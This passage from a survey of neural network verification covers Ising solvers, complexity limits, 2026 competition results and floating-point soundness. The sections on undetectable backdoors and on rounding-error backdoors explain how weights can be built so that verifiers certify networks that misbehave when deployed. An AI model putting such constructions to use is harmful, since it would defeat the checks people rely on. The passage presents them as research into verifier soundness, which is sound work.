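| Gurobi, a commercial solver | 1,273 | 61.4 s |
| D-Wave quantum annealer | 356 | 0.72 s |

The Digital Annealer, a classical chip, solved the QUBO about 168 times faster than Gurobi. But the QUBO format suits annealers, and the comparison doesn't include a classical verifier working on the original network. The quantum annealer's best sample broke most of the constraints. The QUBO connects many pairs of variables that have no direct link on the quantum chip, so the machine has to represent one variable with a chain of several qubits.

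None of these runs gives a lower limit. Every result that Singh and colleagues report is a counterexample.

Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks*, designed a chip for the same kind of QUBO. The chip calculates in the memory that stores the coefficients, which avoids moving data back and forth. It produces the randomness that annealing needs by reading the memory at a reduced voltage, which flips some stored bits. As the voltage rises, these errors become rarer and the search settles.

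Vadlamani and colleagues accept solutions from the chip that violate some constraints. They apply the proposed pixel changes to the image and run the network on the result. This is a sensible way to use an unreliable solver, because a wrong penalty or a flipped bit can't create a false counterexample. However, the chip is performing an attack, so it can show only that a network is not robust. They project that the chip would converge 178 times faster than a conventional processor, with 1,538 times better power efficiency. They measured the error rates on a prototype chip but obtained the verification results from simulation.

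### Logarithmic encodings and smooth activations

Li and colleagues try to reduce the number of bits a general network needs. A common encoding of an activation function with k straight pieces uses k binary variables, one for each piece. Their encoding instead numbers the pieces in binary, which takes only log2(k) variables, rounded up. Neighbouring pieces have codes that differ in a single bit, which lets a few linear constraints select the right piece.

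Li and colleagues report that their encoding halves the number of binary variables, from 192 to 96, for a digit classifier with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 ReLUs, and 10 outputs. The halving is relative to an encoding with two variables per ReLU. The big-M encoding of Tjeng and colleagues uses one variable per ReLU, so it also needs 96. The encoding of Li and colleagues does save variables for functions with many pieces, where six variables can replace 64, but a ReLU has only two pieces.

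Many pieces are useful for smooth activations. Li and colleagues enclose a smooth function between two staircases, one below and one above. For the sigmoid, if z is between 0 and 0.5, the lower staircase gives 0.5 and the upper one gives 0.622. Li and colleagues carry both values through the network, much as interval arithmetic does. If a function both rises and falls, they must first write it as the difference of two functions that never fall.

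The gap between the resulting limits and the true worst margin shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the widest step. A fine enough staircase therefore settles any specification whose worst margin isn't exactly zero. The constant of proportionality is a product of the sizes of the layers' weights, so a deep network may need very narrow steps. The guarantee also depends on finding the true minimum of the staircase problem. In a test on 100 images with a sigmoid version of the digit network, the share of conclusive results approached 100% as the number of steps rose from 2 to 64.

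For larger problems, Li and colleagues also use Benders decomposition. When the master problem yields a pattern that no input can produce, they look for a small group of neurons whose settings conflict. With the earlier layers' pattern fixed, each neuron's setting confines the input to one side of a flat boundary. By Helly's theorem, if a collection of such regions in n dimensions has no common point, then some n + 1 of them have none. In a network with four inputs, every such conflict therefore involves at most five neurons of one layer, and one cut can exclude every pattern that contains it.

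They tested this on a network that detects forged banknotes, with four inputs and three hidden layers of eight ReLUs. At the largest radius, the new cuts reduced the average number of master problems from 1,578 to 230 and the average time from 20.6 seconds to 1.4. Over all six radii, the method was 13.41 times faster than Benders decomposition with standard cuts. Gurobi solved every master problem, so the test did not use an Ising machine. The comparison also leaves out the time Gurobi would need to solve the whole mixed-integer program, which may be very short for a network with only 24 ReLUs.

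Li and colleagues partly overstate the power of the cuts. They calculate that each cut removes at least 524,288 of the network's 16.8 million patterns, which is correct for a conflict in the first layer. In the second layer, a cut applies only if all eight first-layer neurons have the same settings as when the conflict was found, so a five-neuron conflict removes 2,048 patterns. For an image with 784 pixels, Helly's theorem allows conflicts of up to 785 neurons, so it gives no useful limit for a network with 96 neurons.

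The procedure classifies a network as robust only when no pattern satisfies all the cuts. Gurobi can prove that none is left, which supplies the missing lower limit, but an Ising solver's failure to find another pattern doesn't prove this. Li and colleagues suggest storing rejected patterns so that the hardware can't return them again, but this doesn't show that the search has covered every pattern.

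### An optical machine against a classical solver

Li and colleagues ran a coherent Ising machine, which represents spins with pulses of light, but only on a network that classifies iris flowers. That network was small enough to write entirely as a QUBO, with an average of 198 to 338 bits for the ReLU version. The times below are for that version.

| Solver and format | Time |
|---|---|
| Gurobi, mixed-integer program | 0.3 to 0.5 ms |
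| Optical machine, QUBO | 2.5 to 12 ms |
| Gurobi, QUBO | 1.1 s at the smallest radius, over 5 s at the rest |

The optical machine was far faster than Gurobi on the QUBO but slower than Gurobi on the mixed-integer program. Converting a problem to a QUBO can make a classical solver much slower, so the 168-fold speedup on the binary network is weak evidence of how an annealer compares with a good classical verifier.

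For the ReLU network, the optical machine found a counterexample for every flower that had one. For the sigmoid network at a radius of 0.8, it found counterexamples for 52 flowers, while the exact method found them for 53. Treating the machine's failure to find a counterexample as proof that none existed would have wrongly certified the remaining flower.

An Ising solver could still be useful in a complete search if another method provided the lower limits, as β-CROWN does for the local solver in E-Globe. A semidefinite relaxation could also provide them. Each bit satisfies the quadratic constraint a² = a, so the lifting from the start of this section also gives a proven lower limit on the minimum of a QUBO. Comparing that limit with the value of the solver's best setting gives an optimality gap. However, the relaxation's matrix needs a row for every bit, and the limit applies to the rounded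 problem, so the rounding error would need a separate bound.

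## How hard is the search, and how large a network can it handle?

Every exact method described so far may have to check an exponential number of cases. Complexity theory suggests that no exact method will avoid this, because a verifier that was always fast could also be used to solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm. Many practical problems can still be solved, but the size of the network doesn't reliably predict which ones.

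### A logic problem written as a network

The 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses. Each clause names three conditions and holds if at least one of them does. Bollig uses an example with four variables and three clauses:

(x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or x2 or not x3) and (not x2 or x3 or x4)

In 2017, Guy Katz and the other developers of Reluplex showed how to turn such a formula into a ReLU network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. One ReLU then checks each clause:

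c1 = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3)

c2 = ReLU(x1 − x2 + x3 − 1)

c3 = ReLU(x2 − x3 − x4)

If every input is 0 or 1, each of these values is 0 when its clause holds and 1 when it fails. But the inputs can also be fractions, and setting all of them to 0.5 makes every clause value 0, whatever the formula. The network therefore needs two more ReLUs per variable:

bi = 0.5 − ReLU(xi − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − xi)

This is the distance from xi to the nearer of 0 and 1. Let the margin be the sum of all the c and b values. It is never negative, and it is zero only at an input that satisfies the formula, such as (0, 1, 1, 0). So any counterexample to "the margin is positive" is a solution of the formula, and proving that none exists proves that the formula has no solution.

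The 2026 verification competition used this construction in a benchmark called SAT ReLU. It has 100 formulas with 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. Half of the formulas have a solution. Because the answers are known in advance, the benchmark can reveal errors in the verifiers.

3-SAT is NP-complete. This means that it belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, and that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast one for every problem in the class. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size (polynomial time). Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists, an assumption written P ≠ NP.

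Finding a counterexample is in NP, because checking a proposed activation pattern takes only one linear program. Sälzer and Lange, in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), repaired flaws in both halves of the original NP-completeness proof. Proving that no counterexample exists is coNP-complete, as Bollig notes. Researchers generally believe that coNP-complete problems don't always have short proofs. If they are right, some true specifications have no proof that can be checked quickly.

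Restricting the network's structure doesn't make the search much easier. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT, even with one hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard if every ReLU has only one input with a non-zero weight. Without any ReLUs, the problem is a linear program and therefore easy. The paper attributes the hardness to the number of ReLUs. Only the unstable ones need case splits, so a huge network can still be easy to search if few of its ReLUs are unstable.

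For activations that are not piecewise linear, it may not even be known whether an algorithm exists. Bollig describes a general specification language for networks that may use ReLUs, sigmoids, the similarly shaped tanh, and a variant of the ReLU that grows logarithmically for positive inputs. Nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide, for every specification in this language, whether it holds. This question is equivalent to a long-open problem about the exponential function posed by the logician Alfred Tarski.

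### Approximate answers and few inputs

A rough estimate of the worst margin is no easier to compute, because if the formula above had no solution, its margin would be at least 1 everywhere. Rounding each variable of any input to 0 or 1 would then leave some clause unsatisfied. If the rounding moved the variables by a total distance d, that clause's value at the original input would be at least 1 − d and the b values would add up to d, so together they would total at least 1.

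The minimum is therefore either 0 or at least 1, and any method that always came within 0.4 of it would solve 3-SAT. If the output weights are multiplied by 1,000, a method that always came within 400 would do the same. So if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed accuracy for all networks. Relaxations can still give good bounds on many networks. Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proved a related limit in 2018 for estimating the smallest distortion that changes a label.

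Limiting the number of inputs helps more. In the running example, each neuron switches along a line in the square. A hundred lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 pieces, far fewer than the 2^100 patterns that a hundred neurons would otherwise allow. With n inputs and one hidden layer of N neurons, the number of pieces grows roughly as N^n. For any fixed number of inputs, a search can therefore check every piece in polynomial time, and this also holds for any fixed number of layers. But the search soon becomes impractical as n grows, and Vincent Froese and colleagues showed in 2025 that, under a standard assumption about 3-SAT, no algorithm can do much better than this enumeration.

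If the depth is unlimited, the problem is NP-hard even for a network with one input. A few ReLUs can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretch it back to full length. Repeating this turns a single number into a list of zeros and ones, which can serve as the variables of a 3-SAT formula.

### Bad inputs that no efficient search finds

Cryptography offers ways to build a network that hides its bad inputs. NP-hardness doesn't, because it shows only that some problems are probably hard. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), describe two ways to plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets whoever planted it change the model's answer.

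The first method works for any model and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker adds a component that reads part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the output if the signature is valid. The attacker can make almost any input trigger the backdoor by slightly altering it so that it contains a valid signature.

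For anyone else, finding an input on which the original and altered models differ amounts to forging a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, a polynomial-time search that can only query the two models has at most a negligible chance of finding one. Someone who can read the weights may notice the signature check and become suspicious, but still can't produce a triggering input, because the weights contain only the public key.

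The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to models with randomly drawn features, where training sets only the weights that combine them. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random draw. For random Fourier features, one such type of model, the proof assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. For a simple type of random ReLU network, it assumes that another problem, sparse principal component analysis, is hard.

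The second result also limits verifiers. Suppose the input region around an image includes the altered version that triggers the backdoor. A sound verifier never certifies the backdoored model there. If it were also fast and often certified clean models of the same type, its answers would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. A fast, sound verifier must therefore fail to certify nearly all the clean models too.

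These results don't show that ordinary training produces such backdoors, and they don't rule out every defence. In 2025, Goldwasser and three other researchers showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that one can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, if the correct labels follow a simple enough pattern, such as one close to a linear function.

### What verifiers solved in 2026

Unlike the theory, which concerns the hardest problems, the yearly competition tests problems that researchers consider useful. Ladner and colleagues report that the main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 problems. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and the rules limited the total time for a benchmark to six hours. Tools that finished within the limit earned no extra points for speed.

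On each benchmark, the best tool received 100 points and the others received a proportional share, so the highest possible total was 2,400. The table shows the top four tools and a simple baseline that came ninth. Wrong answers, which the next section discusses, also lowered some scores.

| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
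| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple (baseline) | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

Vibecheck, a new tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came within 3% of the winner's score.

SuperSimple runs a PGD attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. It entered only 17 of the benchmarks, which explains some of the difference. Still, a basic attack was enough to find most known counterexamples, while most proofs needed more than a single relaxation.

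The winner solved 94% of the problems, but that rate may not hold for the problems people care about. A benchmark entered the main track only if at least half of the participating teams voted for it. Almost a third of the problems came from a single benchmark of small text classifiers with 128 hidden neurons each.

### Where the search runs out of time

Certified training, described earlier, produces networks that are easier to verify, but verifying them can still take too long. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with a recent certified training method and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

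| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Proven robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

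Of the 60,000 searches, 2,994 (5%) ended without an answer, after using nearly 35 days of computing time in total. Even this small share can change the conclusion. For CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the true robust accuracy lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one, so the wide network may be more robust even though its proven accuracy is lower.

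The networks trained for the larger radius of 8/255 had far fewer undecided images, probably because the stronger training left fewer neurons unstable. However, these networks misclassified more than 40% of the unaltered images.

Kaulen chose 60 of these problems for the competition, ten per network, and deliberately favoured hard ones. α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. SuperSimple found all 11 counterexamples that any tool found, but it did not prove for any problem that no counterexample exists.

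### Why size is a poor guide

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its input has 150,528 numbers, and the benchmark's regions allow changes to anything from a single pixel to the whole image. α,β-CROWN must have solved some of these problems, because a score of zero on any benchmark would have limited its total to 2,300.

Changing one pixel leaves most of the network's early calculations untouched. The first layer of VGG-16 computes 64 features at each position in the image, and each feature depends on a 3-by-3 patch of pixels. One pixel can therefore affect only 9 positions, or 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons, and the search can treat the rest as constants. The change spreads in later layers, but it is often too small to switch many neurons on or off. If the whole image can change, every neuron in the first layer can vary,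 and far more of them may be unstable.

Other benchmarks show the same pattern.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned control certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
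| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The image generators draw a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates that distance from the picture. The verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. These networks can be much larger than the classifiers in the table, but they have only five inputs, each of which varies within a small range. The percentages aren't a fair comparison of difficulty because the benchmarks have different time limits, and the CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that CROWN could verify on its own.

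More direct evidence comes from ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons, which makes it harder to verify. One can do something similar to the running example. On the small region where x1 lies between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.4 and 0.4, z1 ranges from 0.1 to 1.4, so the first neuron is stable. The formula

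h1 = 0.7 + ReLU(z1 − 0.7) − ReLU(0.7 − z1)

gives the same output everywhere in that region, but both of its ReLUs are unstable.

### Searching most or all of the domain

When a network has few inputs, a verifier can search a much larger region than the area around a single example. Dividing each of five input ranges into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, which is manageable. The same division for a digit image with 784 pixels gives 10^784 boxes.

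The standard example is ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft to turn when they risk a collision. It has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers. The five inputs describe the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and the five outputs are scores for the possible advisories. Researchers check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. The input regions cover large parts of the domain rather than small neighbourhoods.

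When Katz and colleagues introduced these problems in 2017, some took days and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

Learned safety certificates go further and cover every state of a bounded control problem. A certificate is a network that marks some of a system's states as safe. The verifier has to prove two things:

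1. Every state marked safe satisfies the safety constraint, such as keeping a minimum distance from an obstacle.
2. From every state marked safe, the controller moves the system to another state marked safe.

Together, these imply that a system starting in a state marked safe stays safe indefinitely, even though the verifier has examined only one step. The competition's benchmark is based on control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all twelve of its problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. A proof applies to a mathematical model of the system, which the benchmark builds into the network, so it may not hold for the real machine if the model is wrong.

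A small number of inputs doesn't guarantee an easy search, however, as the quadrotor controller in the section on branch and bound showed.

### Global robustness

Global robustness extends the local property to the whole domain by requiring any two nearby inputs to receive the same label. Taken literally, this is impossible for any classifier that uses more than one label, because two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close.

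Researchers therefore take the network's confidence into account. An earlier definition requires that if the network is confident about an input, no nearby input may receive a different label, even with low confidence. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) found that this can rule out networks that seem reasonably secure. It proposes a weaker definition, which requires two nearby inputs to receive the same label only if the network is confident about both. This suits a system that passes uncertain cases to a person, but a network that is never confident satisfies it automatically. Neither definition requires the labels to be correct.

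The verifier now has to search over pairs of inputs, which means following two runs of the same network at once. Bounding each run separately loses the fact that the inputs are close. In the running example, the margin ranges from 0.5 to 2.5 over the square, so separate bounds show only that two margins differ by at most 2. Suppose the two inputs differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. Then z1 and z2 can each differ by at most 0.2, and a ReLU never increases a difference. The margins can therefore differ by at most 0.4. (The true limit is 0.2, because z1 and z2 can't both change by 0.2 at once.)

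Athavale and colleagues apply this idea layer by layer. They represent each run's possible values as a zonotope, a flat-sided set that records how the neurons' values depend on shared variables, and they use a third zonotope to represent the difference between the runs. They proved that the method is sound and checked the main steps of the proof with Isabelle, a program for verifying mathematical proofs. As with any relaxation, a property may still hold when the method fails to prove it.

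The best previous method could handle networks with about 15 ReLUs. The new method handles networks with a wide layer of 500 ReLUs or six layers of 50 each, and up to 561 inputs. The test cases include a network that recognises human activity from wearable sensors and one that classifies particles at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Local verifiers can handle networks with thousands of neurons, so global robustness is still much harder to verify.

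## Can rounding errors or a faulty verifier break a proof?

A finished search proves a statement about a network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network rounds almost every intermediate result. The verifier usually rounds too, and its code may contain bugs. Many of these errors are harmless or easy to catch, but some let a false specification pass as proved.

### Real numbers and rounded ones

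Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits. Near 10^8, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so 10^8 + 1 rounds to 10^8. This means (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 gives 0, while (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 gives the correct answer, 1. In the 64-bit format, both orders give 1.

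A neuron also adds up a list of numbers, and rounding can make its output depend on the order of the additions. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that this order depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once, and can change at random from run to run. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if its bounds hold for every result the deployed network can produce.

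In the running example, ordinary rounding hardly matters because the errors are around 10^-7 and the worst margin is 0.5. Rounding matters when the worst margin is very close to zero, or when somebody has designed the network to magnify the error. For instance, the example's margin m could be changed to m − 3(1 − t), where t = (10^8 + 1) − 10^8. In exact arithmetic t is 1, so the margin is unchanged and the proof that the specification holds is still correct. In 32-bit arithmetic t is 0, so every margin drops by 3, to between −2.5 and −0.5, and the deployed network violates the specification on every input.

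### A neuron that leaks

MIP solvers also use floating point, so they have to accept values within a small tolerance. Suppose a solver treats any number within 10^-5 of a whole number as whole, and the encoding uses the loose bounds l = −10^4 and u = 10^4. The constraint h ≤ u·a should force h to be 0 when the neuron is off, but the solver accepts a = 10^-5 as 0, which lets h be as large as 0.1. When the neuron is active, the solver similarly accepts a = 1 − 10^-5 as 1, and the constraint h ≤ z − l(1 − a) then lets h exceed z by 0.1.

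If the running example's constant is 2.1, the true minimum is 0.1. At (1, 0) the leaks allow h1 and h2 to be 1.1 each, so the solver reports a margin of −0.1, a violation that doesn't exist. Running the network at (1, 0) gives 0.1, which shows the mistake. With the correct bounds of −2 and 2, each leak would be only 0.00002, which is another reason to compute tight bounds.

This kind of leak only adds behaviour, so it can't hide a real counterexample, but other solver errors can. Rounding may lead the solver to discard a case that contains a real solution. A solver may also stop once its optimality gap is below some tolerance. If the verifier then treats the best value found as the true minimum, it can miss a slight violation.

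### Verified networks that misbehave

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding errors can be exploited. They searched for inputs to a trained network that disproved a complete verifier's claims of robustness, which were unreliable because the verifier did not account for floating-point error. An incomplete verifier's looser bounds offer some protection, because it tends to reject the borderline cases that a tiny error can flip, but Jia and Rinard also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

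In 2021, Zombori and colleagues attacked the MIP solver inside the verifier by building a network with a backdoor whose numbers cause errors in the solver. Szász and colleagues repeated this attack on ten verifier configurations. Five detected the backdoor, three missed it, and two gave no usable result. All three that missed it use an optimisation solver.

Szász and colleagues built their own attacks, which exploit the difference between the exact network and the deployed one. They started with the 4,804-ReLU digit classifier from the section on mixed-integer programs and added a neuron that sums constants, much like t above. If the sum differs from its usual value, a backdoor changes the predicted label. The altered network classifies 98.11% of test images correctly when the backdoor is off and 0.11% when it is on. In one version, the order of the additions determines whether the backdoor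 is on. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, this version classified 0.11% of images correctly when it received them one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten.

They then ran the ten verifier configurations, including MIPVerify, by Tjeng and colleagues, on 100 images. A verifier passed if it never certified the altered network as robust.

| What triggers the backdoor | Passed | Failed |
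|---|---|---|
| Precision | none | all ten |
| Order, easy version | all ten | none |
| Order, harder version | DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | MIPVerify, MN-BAB, GCP-CROWN, three configurations of β-CROWN |
| Order, hardest version | none | all ten |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four passes on the harder version to luck, since none of these methods is guaranteed to cover every order. The hardest version is also the least realistic, because its backdoor stayed off in all eight environments they tried. All these attacks need someone to choose the weights, so they don't show that ordinary training produces such networks. For ordinary networks, Szász and colleagues cite a weaker result from 2025, when Shanmugavelu and colleagues created adversarial inputs just by changing the order of operations.

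### Rounding outwards

A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 in 32-bit arithmetic, the addition gives a range from 10^8 to 10^8 + 8, and the subtraction then gives a range from 0 to 8. This range contains both the exact answer, 1, and the rounded answer, 0.

But outward rounding may not cover a different order of additions. Suppose a neuron adds eight ones, then 10^8, then −10^8. Every step is exact, so the verifier's range contains only 8. If a machine instead starts with 10^8, it rounds away each 1 and ends with 0. The hardest test above uses this effect.

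Szász and colleagues prove that intervals computed with outward rounding always contain the exact result. They also contain the deployed network's result if the verifier uses the same number format and order of additions as the network. If the order is unknown, the verifier would have to find one that gives the lowest result. Simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first don't always find such an order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard.

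The more practical solution is to fix the deployment environment and verify the network there. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and has a bounded rounding error. Additions in this format are exact unless a sum is too large to store, so their order doesn't matter.

### Which errors can hide a counterexample

Quantisation, which stores a network's values in fewer bits, also changes the network. If the running example's constant is 2.2, the worst margin is 0.2. Storing the constant in steps of 0.5 rounds it to 2.0, and the worst margin falls to zero, which violates the specification. A proof for the original network therefore doesn't apply to the quantised one, which the user has to verify separately.

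A verifier may miss a violation if it replaces a smooth activation function, such as a sigmoid, with a few straight pieces and ignores the difference. If it instead encloses the function between two bounds, as CROWN does, the approximation can make the result inconclusive but can't hide a violation.

| Source of error | Can hide a counterexample | Can leave a case undecided | Can report a false counterexample |
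|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation with valid bounds | no | yes | no |
| Time limit | no | yes | no |
| Solver accepts nearly whole numbers | no | yes | yes |
| Solver wrongly discards a case | yes | no | no |
| Verifier rounds bounds to the nearest number | yes | yes | no |
| Verifier rounds bounds outwards | no, for the exact network | yes | no |
| Deployment uses another precision or order | yes | no | yes |
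| Quantisation after the proof | yes | no | yes |
| Activation replaced by an approximation | yes | no | yes |
| Activation enclosed between bounds | no | yes | no |
| Bug in the verifier | yes | yes | yes |

(The rows for relaxation and enclosed activations assume that the verifier runs the network before it reports a counterexample.)

A time limit makes a complete verifier behave like an incomplete one, as Tjeng and colleagues note, but the user can raise the limit to settle more cases. Running the deployed network on a reported counterexample catches nearly all the errors in the last column. The errors in the first column are more dangerous because no single run can reveal them. The QUBO penalty errors described earlier also belong in the first column if someone treats the solver's failure to find a counterexample as a proof.

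### Checking the counterexamples

Whether a counterexample is accepted can depend on the tolerance used to check it. Suppose the running example's constant is 2.00001, so that the true minimum is 0.00001 and the specification holds. The input (1.00001, 0) lies slightly outside the square and has a margin of −0.00001. In earlier years, the verification competition accepted inputs that broke the limits by no more than a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove a specification while another "disproved" it, and both answers could count as correct.

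In 2026, the organisers accepted only inputs that met the original limits exactly. They checked the network's output on each one with a fixed version of the same software. They kept a tolerance of 10^-4 on the output because two correct programs can round differently. An input that counted as a violation only because of this tolerance earned full points, but they didn't penalise a tool for claiming a proof that it contradicted. In the example, (1, 0) lies inside the square and has a margin of 0.00001, so it would earn full points even though it isn't a counterexample. Contradictory answers can therefore still both earn points, but only in borderline cases.

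The organisers also published how many incorrect results each tool gave in the main track. The count includes violations that a tool claimed without supplying a counterexample.

| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
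| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none. The totals don't separate false proofs from bad counterexamples, and the difference is important because anyone can catch a bad counterexample by running the network on it. Agate's developer reports that a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid, and Agate lost its whole score as a result. NeuralSAT had no penalties on at least 14 of the 24 benchmarks, so its 94 errors came from at most ten. That suggests a few specific faults more than rounding errors scattered at random.

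A tool with no recorded wrong answers could still be unsound. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports a proof if it finds no violation of the specification. Its developer describes these proofs as high-confidence but unsound. On the image-generator benchmark, SobolBox received credit for nine proofs, more than any other tool, because nobody had produced a counterexample to them. Two of its other answers on that benchmark were wrong, and the penalties reduced its score to zero.

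### Problems with known answers

A false proof is easier to catch when a counterexample is already known. *SoundnessBench* (2024) provides 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. Its developers chose these inputs in advance, then trained each network to misclassify them while giving correct and stable answers on most other inputs. Standard attacks usually fail to find the counterexamples, so a verifier has to attempt a proof, and any proof it reports despite a hidden counterexample is false. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

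The α,β-CROWN team submitted a version of the benchmark to the competition. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every problem in that year's version had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably came from a bug.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, did the reverse and built problems that have no counterexample. One method begins the network with functions such as

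ReLU(−1 − x) + ReLU(x − 1),

which is zero for every x from −1 to 1. Whatever follows receives the same values throughout the region, so its output is constant however large it is. Another method computes the smallest distortion that changes a label and sets the region's radius just below it. In the running example with a constant of 1.5, that distortion is 0.75. At 99.9% of that radius the worst margin is 0.0015, so the network is safe, but only just.

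Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 problems. Marabou reported five false counterexamples, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT reported none. Numerical tolerances were the main cause. Using a related set of unsafe networks, Troxell and colleagues also found a bug in a verifier they don't name that produced false proofs. A classifier is unsafe if any rival label can win, so the verifier checked the rivals one at a time, but one of its routines returned only the last result. The verifier could therefore report that a network was safe when an earlier rival could win but the last couldn't. The developers have since fixed the bug.

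Some of the "known" answers in this benchmark have weaker support than others. The smallest distortions in 31 of the problems come from a MIP solver, which has its own tolerances. For 22 others, Troxell and colleagues ran a numerical search from 50 random starting points and kept the problem if the search found no point where the label changes. A local search can miss such a point, as PGD did in the first section.

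The SAT ReLU benchmark also has known answers, and the organisers plan to explore using such answers directly in the scoring. Under the 2026 rules, tools lost points for a false proof only if some tool found a valid counterexample.

ACT's developers use a check that takes less computation and doesn't need known answers. They run the network on sampled inputs and compare each neuron's value with the verifier's bounds. In the running example, an incorrect upper bound of 0.5 on both neurons led to a false minimum of 1.5. A single run at (1, 0) would reveal the mistake, because both neurons output 1. But the check misses any error that the sampled inputs don't expose.

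### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could also write out its proof so that a small, separate program can check it. For the running example, the proof would list the three cases from the section on branch and bound and the inequalities that settle each one. If h1 is inactive, for instance,

h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, so m ≥ 1.5 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 ≥ 0.5.

The checker would confirm these steps using exact fractions. It would also confirm that the cases cover the whole square and that the bounds behind each inequality are valid. The user would then have to trust the checker but not the verifier.

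Rounding during the search would do little harm. In β-CROWN, for example, a slightly inaccurate multiplier only makes the bound slightly looser. The checker can recompute the bound exactly from the stored multipliers.

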